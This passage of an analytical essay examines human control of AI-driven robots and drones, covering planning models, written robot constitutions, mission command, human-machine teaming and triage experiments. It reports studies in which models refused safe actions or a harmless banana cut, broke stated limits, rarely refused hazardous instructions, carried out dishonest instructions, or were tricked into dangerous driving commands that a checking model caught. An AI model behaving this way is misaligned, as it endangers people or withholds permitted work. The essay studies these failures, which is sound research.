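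Some of the difference is in the instruction. An air-defence radar's signal indicates that the radar is helping to find aircraft at that moment. A face identifies a person who may be fighting, surrendering or asleep, so an instruction based on a face leaves out more of what matters morally.

Van Diggelen and colleagues could accept most of this, since they regard actions and goals as the two ends of a continuum. But their scheme requires system understanding only for goals, and the Harpy's operator also needs it to predict what the weapon will do if the radar switches off during the attack or a neutral ship transmits a similar signal. It would be safer to list everything the instruction leaves open and ask whether the operator can predict how the machine will settle each point. The list for "win the battle" would never end, and van Diggelen and colleagues agree that goal-based control is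 not enough for orders that ambiguous.

### Robots that take orders in ordinary language

Until recently, people had to give robots goals in a form that a planner could use, such as a point on a map. Some robots now accept ordinary speech or writing. They use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into the robot's movements.

Google's robots combine a VLA with a planning model. In the September 2025 system, the planning model breaks a goal into steps and passes each one to the VLA as an instruction in plain language (Google DeepMind, 2025). It can also search the web. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's new planning model, released in July 2026, as a "high-level brain for robots". The model follows a continuous video feed, tracks the task's progress, and can repeat a step that failed.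 In one demonstration, it directed Spot, a dog-shaped robot made by Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack on request. SiliconANGLE reports that the VLA released alongside the new planning model controls a humanoid robot's whole body, not just its hands.

It is hard for a robot to detect when it has reached a goal. Hansen and Xu report a test in which the planning model had to place each frame of a video in one of five bands, from just started to nearly finished. It chose the right band 57.4 percent of the time, more often than competing models did. In another test, the model had to find the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3 percent, and it was off by about a second on average. Stopping a second late can spill coffee on the table or burn someone who is holding the cup.

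These models make it much easier to give a robot a goal, but they make the system harder to understand. In the drone's planner, an engineer could at least look up w. A VLA has learned its behaviour from data and contains no explicit value for how many seconds avoiding a spill is worth. People may also credit a robot they can talk to with more common sense than it has. Somebody who says "clear the table" would expect a human helper to leave the heart pills where they are, and may wrongly expect the same of the robot.

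However, the planning model writes out its steps in words. If the robot displays "put the pills in the bin" and waits before it moves, the user can stop it. The user would then be supervising the robot as well as giving it a goal, but still couldn't tell from the text how hard the robot will grip a person's arm.

### Do written rules keep these robots safe?

Since the models can process ordinary language, designers can also write safety rules in it and include them with every request. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a set of rules a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They wanted rules more detailed than the best-known example, Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

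The researchers started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices and had AI models edit dangers into them, for example by adding a small child next to the robot. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for each scene, and rules that would forbid the bad ones. Another process merged the rules into a constitution. To amend a rule, a model generated a case in which the rule would give the wrong result, then reworded the rule to cover it. For instance, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out surgery, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

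The team's ASIMOV benchmark asks a model whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation and compares the answer with human judgements. Sermanet and colleagues ran it in a normal mode and in an adversarial one. In the adversarial mode, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still to follow its constitution, which shows how much the rules can do when the model's own judgement is no help. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where guessing would score about 50 percent:

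| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines based on the idea of a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3 percent is the average of the two modes. In normal mode, the longest constitution improved on no constitution by only about four percentage points, and some of that gain may come from the test's wording, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. A two-line constitution did slightly better than one with 128 rules. The long constitution was most useful when the model's own values were unreliable, which makes sense because a model can follow a rule such as "stay inside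 the fence" without knowing what is good.

Sermanet and colleagues say one advantage of constitutions is that people can read and change them. But a constitution of almost 300,000 characters is as long as a short book, and few people would check it properly before switching on a robot. The researchers point to a version of about 17,000 characters that averaged 81.7 percent, which looks like a better trade-off.

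Rules can also make a model's judgements worse. On questions based on hospital injury reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7 percent with no constitution and 87.6 percent with Asimov's laws, though six generated rules raised the score to 94.7 percent. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a check on the first. They gave the checking model seven dangerous driving commands, such as one to hit a pedestrian, that attackers had tricked another model into producing. It caught all seven with some constitutions, and also with no constitution if its prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. This suggests that an independent check may matter more than the exact rules, but seven commands is a very small sample.

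None of these tests involved a moving robot. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests centred on rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. A successor to the first ASIMOV benchmark goes beyond such tests. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used it to test the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Given a written description of a risky situation, these three identified the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. Models were worse at judging whether a particular action would make the situation safer, where the top models reached 74 percent. They also recognised risks less well in video than in text.

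In the most relevant test of written rules, each model received a picture and a statement of the robot's physical limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Each model broke the stated limit in between 38.6 and 75 percent of its responses. The smaller, faster models that would fit on board a robot generally did worse across the benchmark. However, after extra training on only 200 examples, one of Google's robot models broke the limits less often than any of the major models, so companies can probably fix much of this problem for limits that engineers can list.

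A model may also recognise a danger and still follow the instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in simulated homes. In one from 2024, the AI agents refused only 5 to 10 percent of hazardous instructions. In another, even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost nothing. In a third, prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

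Newer models do better, at least in their makers' tests. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robot models perceived injury risks better than its general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6 percent in text and 10 percent in video. Hansen and Xu say that the July model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced a test of whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when it is uncertain, which is useful when a robot's goal is ambiguous. The 2025 violation rates are therefore out of date, but nobody can tell from the newer results how often such a robot would hurt someone in a real home.

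*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct humanoids alongside people, in sessions of 100 turns. It describes behaviour ranging from refusing safe actions to outright safety violations, and favours having the language model reason about context while a separate, conventional program enforces the hard limits. That seems right for a rule like "stop if anyone is within a metre", which a simple sensor can check. A conventional program can't enforce "be respectful to mourners", so the language model would have to handle that rule alone.

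### What people ask for when they only have to name a goal

A machine may misread a person's goal, but a person may also choose a goal because it is conveniently vague. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that less direct control gives people more opportunity to evade responsibility.

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to this, using software rather than robots, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Other participants had a program report for them. Among those who wrote rules for what it should report for each roll, about 75 percent were honest. Among those who only set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16 percent were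 honest. A third group chose the examples the program would learn from, and their honesty fell between that of the other two groups.

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6", which is plainly a lie. Moving a setting towards profit has the same effect but doesn't feel like lying. The stakes were small and nobody got hurt, so a military commander might not behave the same way. But an operator who would never write "fly low over the mourners" might happily write "photograph every street by noon, whatever happens".

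The team also found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. When an organisation replaces a human helper with a machine, it loses the safeguard of someone who might refuse to cheat.

### Mission command

Armies have long experience of giving goals to people. In mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the intended result and the limits, and leaves the method to subordinates. The practice goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. If subordinates know what the commander is trying to achieve, they can still act sensibly when they lose contact or when the situation changes.

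Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this to robots, under the name "meaningful human command". Their reasons are jammed links, the need for speed, and the fact that armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command. The term comes from an earlier paper by S. Kate Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives" for weapons, modelled on the documents in which patients say how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide.

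In the five-pattern scheme, an operator who gives a robot a goal must be able to predict what the robot will do. Hepworth and colleagues accept that this may sometimes be impossible, and aim to shape the robot's decisions through constraints and preferences that resemble the commander's own.

A fictional battle illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded and aircraft can't reach the unit, so the commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take him to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then repeats the main points of the mission back to the commander.

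On the way, a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour that keeps the vehicle hidden adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. When the vehicle is partway round, the commander learns of the detour and approves it.

Repeating the orders is a sensible feature that any goal-based robot could have, because it lets the human catch a misunderstanding before the robot sets off. The detour is harder to judge. Hepworth and colleagues present it as disciplined initiative, the military term for acting independently within the commander's intent. But the commander had said when to report and not what to do if the report failed, so the robot followed a default that its designers had built in. The detour worked out well because the commander's only concerns were the casualty's life, concealment and time. If the commander had set the 5 percent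 limit because friendly artillery was about to shell the area beyond the track, the same detour might have killed the patient.

A defender could fairly reply that a human driver might have made the same mistake, and that no commander can write a rule for every fallen tree. But Hepworth and colleagues say that the vehicle's abilities are fictional, so the story shows only what they hope for. We still need trials to find out whether a real machine can interpret intent this well.

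### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Mission command between people relies on more than obedience. A human subordinate can recognize and refuse an unlawful order, and can face a court martial for a bad decision. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, describes initiative as a duty. A robot has no duties in this sense, and nobody can punish it.

Hepworth and colleagues concede part of this. They revisit Robert Bunker's assessment of which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Bunker thought shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative applied only in some respects. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", though they qualify shared understanding and initiative with terms such as "functionally bounded". They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply, because the machine cannot trust anyone, but they think a commander's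 confidence in a well-tested machine may be enough.

They keep responsibility with people. The commander delegates the execution but remains accountable for the mission. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a machine, so there is always a chain of responsibility too. This answers the crude version of the objection, that nobody is responsible.

It doesn't fully answer a subtler version, which concerns reckless acts that no commander could have foreseen. A human subordinate who commits one takes much of the blame, but if a robot does it, that share has to go to someone else. If the commander takes all of it, they answer for behaviour they could not predict, which is close to the moral crumple zone. Hepworth and colleagues would rather rely on controls and accountability across the whole unit, but this risks the problem of many hands.

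The story of the wounded soldier contains a better answer than either of these. Before the operation, people had trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for this kind of mission. A commander can fairly answer for the decision to send a machine on a job it was certified for, and the certifiers can answer for their tests. A commander who gives a robot a goal nobody has tested it on has made a reckless decision, and can be held to account for it even if the robot does well.

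## Working with the robot as a team

A commander who gives a robot a goal has to predict, before it leaves, what it will meet and how it will respond. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this is too much to ask in complex situations, and propose human-machine teaming instead, in which the human and robot share a task and depend on each other. They can work for long periods without communicating, then coordinate when one has something the other needs. The human therefore doesn't have to foresee everything or watch the robot constantly.

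One example is a military house search by two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots. The soldiers stay at the rear while the robots go ahead into tight and dangerous spaces. One robot detects a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, who secure the area and investigate. The other detects the body heat of an insurgent in a closet and leads the soldiers to him, and they arrest him.

Once the robots have gone in, the soldiers have to stay "at the ready", free to do their own part of the job but able to join in at short notice. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect this to take much less effort than real-time control, so one person could handle more robots. A supervisor also stays available, but mainly to check the robot's work, whereas a team member has work of their own, and neither the person nor the robot can finish properly without the other.

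### Depending on each other

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives engineers a method for building robots that can work this way. It distinguishes hard dependence, where one party can't do its part without the other, from soft dependence, where it could manage alone but would do better with help. A robot dog can't handcuff anyone, so it depends on the soldiers for an arrest. The soldiers could climb the stairs without the robot's warning about a loose step, but they would rather have the warning. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mostly in how they handle soft dependence.

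Meeting one need often creates another. For example, a blind person who gets a guide dog to find the way then needs a means of telling the dog where to go. Soldiers who send robots ahead because they can't safely look round a corner then need to know where the robots are.

Johnson and colleagues criticise the usual approach of splitting a task into parts and assigning each part to a human or a machine. If the robots get "search the rooms" and the soldiers get "make arrests", nobody has the job of watching the closet while the soldiers come up the stairs. In their method, the designer rates how well each member could do each part of the task alone, and how much the others could help. If a robot can usually tell an adult from a child in a thermal picture, a simple division of labour would leave that job to the robot. With the ratings, the designer would see that a soldier who looked at the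 picture could catch some of the robot's mistakes, so the robot should be able to send it.

The method then asks what each party must be able to see, predict and influence. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability, and apply them in both directions. In the house search, they might look like this:

| Requirement | What the soldiers need from the robots | What the robots need from the soldiers |
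|---|---|---|
| Observability: each party can pick up what matters about the other's condition and knowledge | Which rooms a robot has searched, what it found and how reliable the finding is | Where the soldiers are and which doors they are covering |
| Predictability: each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it | A robot always stops at a closed door | The soldiers always enter by the route they agreed on |
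| Directability: each party can influence what the other does | A soldier can call a robot back or send it to another room | A robot can warn the soldiers off the stairs or ask them to open a door |

Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide enough of each, not as much as possible. If both robots reported every cupboard, the soldiers might miss the message about the man in the closet. It is hard to judge how much is enough, especially for moral decisions. A robot that reports "no weapons, room clear" has sent the tactically useful information, but the soldiers might enter the next room quite differently if they knew there was a cot in this one.

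Johnson and colleagues used the method in a DARPA contest in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks for disaster robots in simulation. The contest was a reasonable test of coordination, but it did not test whether people made the moral decisions well.

### What eight soldiers said

Van Diggelen and colleagues' study of eight Dutch soldiers working with simulated robot dogs comes closer to the house search. The soldiers walked through a virtual town on a treadmill. The robots were unarmed and had abilities that the researchers expected real robots to have in about eight years. Sometimes a robot worked in view of the soldier, and sometimes out of sight or without a radio connection.

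Besides not wanting to approve many of the robot's activities, the soldiers said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was friendly or hostile. So the researchers required the next design to show where the robot was and what it was doing.

These wishes conflict, because a soldier who gets fewer requests also hears less about what the robot is doing. Teaming is meant to satisfy both by replacing requests for approval with information the soldier can check when convenient. A small map showing each robot's position and current task might be enough. But a soldier checking a map has less attention for the street, so the designer may just have replaced one kind of work with another.

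At a workshop a week later, the soldiers said they wanted robots to serve only as auxiliaries, finding victims and perhaps monitoring heart rates, while people remained responsible. They thought human judgement would still be critical in deciding whom to treat first. They also noticed practical problems that an engineer might overlook. A robot whose camera is 70 centimetres off the ground can miss things that a standing person would see, and an enemy who spots the robot knows that soldiers are probably close behind.

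The study recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. A soldier who can see the robot clearly might feel comfortable even when it is about to make a mistake. The findings are most useful as a list of problems to look for in larger trials.

### How trust grows and disappears

Working as a team requires what van Diggelen and colleagues call justified team trust, which is well-founded confidence in both the human and the robot. For example, a robot may reliably report a man in a closet, but the report doesn't help if the soldier has stopped reading the robot's messages.

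Trust of this kind builds up over repeated work together. The soldiers in the Dutch study expected it to grow slowly and vanish quickly, which van Diggelen and colleagues sum up with the saying "trust comes on foot but goes on horseback". It is partly rational to lose trust faster than one gains it. Suppose a soldier thinks a robot is either good, overlooking a person in 1 occupied room out of 100, or poor, overlooking one in 5. Each occupied room the robot gets right multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. Each failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.20, or 1/20. The robot therefore needs about 14 successes to make up for one failure, since 1.24¹⁴ is about 20.

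The calculation assumes that the soldier finds out about the failures. If the robot overlooks someone who then slips out of a window, the soldier counts the search as a success. Training in buildings where the instructors know who is hiding would give a more accurate record, and the soldiers in the study valued training, briefings and debriefings. The record also has to come from similar work, since 50 searches of empty warehouses give a soldier little reason to trust the robot in a flat full of families.

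New software can make even a good record out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an AI system may follow different rules over time because its makers have updated the model, changed its instructions or given it new tools. Its users may not know. Soldiers would quickly notice if a human teammate's personality changed, but a robot dog looks the same after an update. Units would need to be told about every update that could change the robot's behaviour, and to repeat at least some of the training afterwards.

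### A robot that flags moral decisions

If the soldiers don't watch the robots all the time, something has to tell them when a moral decision comes up. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving this job to the robot, an approach it calls coactive moral decision-making. The human is on standby, and may be doing unrelated work, while the robot carries out the task and checks for morally sensitive situations. When the robot detects one, it alerts the human, hands over the work, explains what is at stake, and helps the human decide, for example by ruling out some options.

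In the house search, a robot might find a locked bedroom with someone moving inside. It stops, sends the soldiers a picture and a sound recording, and reports that the person may be a resident. The soldiers then decide whether to break down the door, call out or wait. The robot has moral software only in a limited sense, because it needs to recognise that the situation is sensitive but not to work out what would be right.

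Van der Waa and colleagues list several drawbacks. The human on standby can't intervene in the machine's work until the machine raises the alarm. The machine's explanation may bias the human's decision, because it could describe the same moving shape as a "possible resident" or a "possible gunman". The handover may also take too long, because a soldier who has been bandaging someone's leg needs time to understand what is behind the door.

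Designers must therefore also decide what the robot does if nobody answers. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier system by Terrence Fong in which a robot could ask a person "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If the answer didn't come in time, the robot's software decided. This default is sensible for rocks, but at the bedroom door it would let the robot make the soldiers' decision whenever they were busy. There, the robot should wait unless waiting is dangerous.

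### When no flag comes

The design's biggest weakness is that soldiers can't tell a missed flag from a mission with nothing to flag. If the robot's software wrongly classifies the bedroom as empty and the robot forces the door, the soldiers don't know that there was anything to decide. Van der Waa and colleagues note a similar danger when a drowsy or distracted human supervisor overlooks a moral decision and the machine in effect makes it. But that supervisor had a chance to notice the decision, which a human who relies on flags doesn't have.

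Making the software more sensitive helps only up to a point. Suppose the robots meet 1,000 situations over several weeks, of which 20 call for a moral decision. The software flags 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980. The soldiers receive 67 flags, 18 of them real, and never hear about the other two cases. If engineers adjust the software to catch 99 percent, it might wrongly flag 20 percent of the harmless situations. The soldiers would then miss almost no real cases, but fewer than one in ten of their roughly 216 flags would be real. They would probably start dismissing flags by habit. These figures are invented, but any imperfect detector involves a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

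Checking afterwards is hard because missed flags are rare. With the first setting, the robot left 933 situations unflagged, and it should have flagged two of them. An officer who reviewed 50 of the 933 recordings at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of those two. Staged tests are more efficient, because the trainers can put a family in the bedroom and see whether the robot raises the alarm. But staged tests cover only the situations the trainers thought of, which is the same problem that made prior control unreliable.

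Machine flagging also raises a problem of principle. Van Diggelen and colleagues include it among the options in their 2023 chapter, as a "light form of moral agency", but they also require that machines make no moral decisions. Choosing to do nothing can be a moral decision, so software that judges a situation harmless and does not flag it seems to have made one.

If people set simple criteria beforehand, the software only applies their decision. "Stop and report whenever you detect a person" leaves the robot almost nothing to interpret, although it will produce many unnecessary stops in a crowded building. Setting criteria beforehand works much less well for "report anything morally sensitive", because the software has to interpret what that covers. A team could reasonably combine fixed triggers for people, weapons and children's belongings with more flexible software to catch some of what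 the triggers miss. The team would then not depend on the flexible software alone.

### Fighter jets and drone wingmen

Van Diggelen and colleagues (2024) considered human control by teaming "not yet feasible". Since then, the US Air Force has begun flying jet drones under the orders of fighter pilots, which it calls teaming. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready drones of this kind by 2032, as part of a planned fleet of 1,000.

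The Air Force spoke of human-machine teaming before its new drones had flown in teams with people. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (Aerotech News, 2025) quotes the Air Force's chief of staff as saying that such aircraft would improve performance "through human-machine teaming". He was speaking when the first prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, made its maiden flight in 2025, which was an early test of a single aircraft. The second prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A, followed in October 2025. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) quotes an Anduril executive saying that no operator with a stick and throttle was flying it behind the scenes. A drone needs this independence from a remote pilot before it can join a team, but independence isn't the same as teamwork.

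Crewed and uncrewed jets did work together that same month, when an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for the new ones (FlightGlobal, *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*). In February 2026 another F-22 pilot sent an MQ-20 on patrols and simulated attacks, this time with software running on the fighter itself. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force Test* notes that a vice president of the drone's maker had admitted it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. The maker's president said the drone had used its sensors to "make independent decisions".

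In July, YFQ-44A drones flew alongside crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios at Creech Air Force Base. The exercise also tested refuelling, loading weapons and preparing the aircraft to fly again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). In October, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A in flight, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* quotes the new chief of staff as saying the flight showed "the power of crewed-uncrewed teaming". The pilot directed only one drone, and the Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

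These flights are progress because a pilot flying one aircraft can now tell a drone what to do without steering it. The trials demonstrated what coactive design calls directability, from human to machine. The reports don't describe the drone warning the pilot, asking a question or proposing a better plan, or the pilot changing course because of something the drone had found. Some of this may have happened without the Air Force saying so. On the public evidence, though, the October flight looks more like a human controlling a machine's goals in real time than teamwork. That is one of the 22 combinations that the five-pattern scheme leaves out.

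Working without radio contact would be a harder test. The F-22 keeps its radio emissions extremely low to avoid detection, which FlightGlobal says has made it difficult to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft. Human wingmen can stop transmitting because each has a good idea of what the other will do. A convincing trial would have the pilot stop transmitting for ten minutes, put a civilian airliner in the drone's path, and check afterwards whether the pilot had correctly predicted the drone's response.

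### Is it feasible yet?

Van Diggelen and colleagues based their verdict on what the software lacked. A robot teammate would have to keep track of what its human partners know and expect, choose when and how to communicate, and manage how their tasks depend on each other. The researchers saw some progress in language models, but not enough. The models have improved considerably since then, and Google's latest robot-planning model has been tested on whether it asks a human for help when uncertain, one of the abilities a robot needs if it is to flag problems to people.

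Research on the moral side of teamwork has moved more slowly. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers, including requirements for sharing information, dividing control, recovering from failures and ensuring that humans can override the robot. The researchers found no case studies with ethical requirements. Engineers can therefore look up how a robot should announce a change of mode, but will find much less on when it should tell a soldier about something morally relevant, such as a child's cot.

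Better communication may not be enough either. Lou and colleagues argue that human and machine can share an accurate picture of the situation while the human loses real oversight. A soldier might know exactly where both robots are and what they have found, but have had no say in their last six changes of plan. Their paper is a commentary, so it identifies the risk without showing how often it occurs. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) offer a useful standard in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, which defines control as the ability to understand, shape, authorise and interrupt the robot's action in the situation where it happens. They propose headsets that would show a robot's planned movements in the room around the user, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test such a system.

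The 2024 conclusion therefore still seems right for a house full of strangers. It may already be too pessimistic for narrower jobs, where a trained crew works with the same robots in a familiar building and a few fixed triggers cover most of what could go wrong.

### Tool or teammate?

Some of the resistance to teaming is to the word itself. When a tool hurts someone, we know to ask the user, because the tool does what its user makes it do. Calling a robot a teammate seems to give it a share of the blame as well as the work. But van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), who tested different ways of dividing triage work between humans and artificial agents, write in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that humans have to be accountable because artificial agents have no legal position. If a robot reports a room as clear and a soldier throws in a grenade that kills a child, the soldier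 can say that a teammate cleared the room, and the manufacturer can say that the soldier should have checked. Van Diggelen and colleagues themselves expect responsibility to become harder to assign as the number and variety of controllers grow.

Lou and colleagues add that shared norms and accountability hold human teammates in check. Nothing similar restrains a robot, which nobody can punish.

Supporters of teaming can reply that the word describes how humans and robots depend on each other in their work, not who deserves the blame. A blind person and a guide dog depend on each other, and each can influence what the other does, but people don't hold the dog legally responsible. The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues likewise treats the robot as a team member but reserves all moral decisions for humans. Calling the robot a tool doesn't settle who is responsible either. Anyone would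 call Uber's test car a tool, yet people still argued over how to divide the blame between its driver and the company.

The supporters are right about design. An engineer who thinks of the robot as a tool may never ask what it needs to know about the soldiers, and the soldiers will be worse off. The critics have a point about behavior, because someone who hears "teammate" every day may start to expect the robot to notice what a decent colleague would. Armies could design the robot as a teammate but write the orders as if it were a tool. Before the search begins, the orders would specify which soldier decides whether to force a door and who takes over if that soldier is hit.

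## The patterns compared on the same task

The soldiers in the house search, the drone crew in Nevada and the people who answer questions from robotaxis had such different jobs that we can't tell from their results which control pattern works better. A fair comparison keeps the job the same and changes only the pattern. We can do this hypothetically with the village drone. Researchers have done it in the laboratory with driving and triage (deciding which patients get scarce medical care).

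### The same procession under each pattern

Suppose the drone reaches the road at 10:50, while the mourners are walking along it. In a second version of the flight, the radio link fails at 10:49. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the procession only to illustrate prior control, but it is just as useful for testing the other patterns.

In direct operation, the operator sees the mourners on live video and decides at about 10:50 whether to climb or turn away. If the link has failed, the drone follows its programmed fallback. Hovering or flying home would spare the mourners, but landing might put the drone down among them.

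With a crew, the analyst may recognise the coffin first, but the person in command has to hear about it in time to decide. The crew also depend on their link to each other. If that link fails while the drone's still works, the pilot keeps flying without knowing what the analyst knows.

A supervisor who must approve each part of the route sees a picture of the road while the drone waits short of it, and can take several minutes to decide. If the link fails, the drone keeps waiting. A supervisor who can only veto has a few seconds to do so, and the drone will fly over the mourners if the link fails, unless its designers programmed it to treat a lost link as a veto.

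With prior control, the operator decided the evening before, using a map and some knowledge of the village, or never decided because they didn't think of funerals. When the operator sets a goal, the outcome depends on what the planner's software can recognise and on numbers a programmer chose. The camera supplies new information at 10:50, but this makes no difference if the software has no category for mourners. A link failure has no effect in either case because the drone wasn't using the link.

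In a team, if the drone flags the procession, the operator decides what to do using the picture and description the drone sends. If the link fails, nobody receives the flag and the drone follows its fallback.

So when the link fails, every pattern that relies on contact turns into prior control, and the fallback is the only instruction left.

Nobody has flown this comparison, so the entries in the next table are estimates.

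| Pattern | Operator workload | Predictability | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct operation | High for the whole flight | High for the drone; the operator sees the village as it is now | Almost immediate, if the operator recognises the mourners |
| Crew | High in total, lower for each person, plus the work of communicating | As above, with more people watching | Depends on the warning reaching the person in command |
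| Supervision with approval | Moderate, and rises with the number of requests | High, since the supervisor sees each part of the route first | Good before each part, weaker once the drone is moving |
| Supervision with a veto | Low, then suddenly high | Fairly high, but supervisors lose track during quiet periods | Only within the time allowed |
| Prior control | High before take-off, none afterwards | High for the drone, low for the village | None until the drone lands |
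| Goal-based control | Lower before take-off, none afterwards | Low for the village, and for the drone too unless the operator has system understanding | None until the drone lands |
| Teaming | Occasional, but the operator must stay available | Depends on how much they have worked together | When the drone flags something or the operator happens to check |

The workload of prior control also depends on how often the operator can reuse the plan. If planning takes an hour and the flight takes half an hour, flying the drone by hand would have been quicker. If the same plan is used for ten flights, planning takes only six minutes per flight, but by the tenth flight the plan relies on old information about the village. For a single flight over people's homes, supervision with approval looks like the best default, because the photographs aren't urgent.

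### Three ways to measure control

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) divides control into three parts that researchers can measure. Subjective control is how much a person feels in control. Normative control is the person's ability to make the human–machine team follow rules from an outside authority, such as medical guidelines. Moral control is the ability to make the team follow the person's own values.

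A system can meet one of these measures and fail another. A machine may follow the guidelines by coincidence, and a person may feel in control of a machine that is about to do something they would hate. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the same three measures. They argued that a person needn't be involved all the time. A system can still count as being under meaningful human control if someone instructs the software beforehand, sees it comply and feels in control, and if its behaviour fits both the guidelines and that person's values. Prior control could therefore qualify in principle.

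Two experiments looked at whether it does in practice. Both used a computer simulation of an emergency unit during a pandemic. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and each had to go to intensive care, an ordinary hospital ward or home. Patients got worse while they waited. Participants first worked alone and then tried three arrangements:

- **Advice.** The software gave information and a recommendation, and the person decided.
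- **Divided work.** The person and the software each decided about some of the patients.
- **Instruction beforehand.** The person answered questions about their values, and the software then decided about every patient while the person watched.

The last of these is close to set-and-forget control, although a true set-and-forget operator couldn't even watch.

### What seven health professionals felt

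Van der Waa and colleagues ran the first experiment in November 2020 with seven health professionals, who thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews afterwards. The professionals felt in complete control when the software gave advice, and five of them ranked this pattern first, mainly because it left every decision to them. However, many changed their decisions when the software disagreed with them. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten people who were not experts.

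When they divided the work with the software, most found it hard to keep an overview, because they could no longer use the beds it filled. They liked being able to take a patient back from the software, and said this gave them some control.

All seven participants were uncomfortable when the software decided alone. It used their own answers about which patients should have priority, but none of them felt they had exercised control by giving those answers. They also felt less responsible for the patients than in the other arrangements. The software could explain its decisions, but one participant complained that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

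Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel more in control when the effects of their control appear quickly. This is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. In the last arrangement, people influenced the software only through answers they had given earlier, and they could no longer overrule it. The software that divided the work used the same kind of answers, but people still felt some control over it because they could reassign patients. The missing override may therefore have mattered more than the delay. The only participant who favoured the last arrangement wanted an override added to it.

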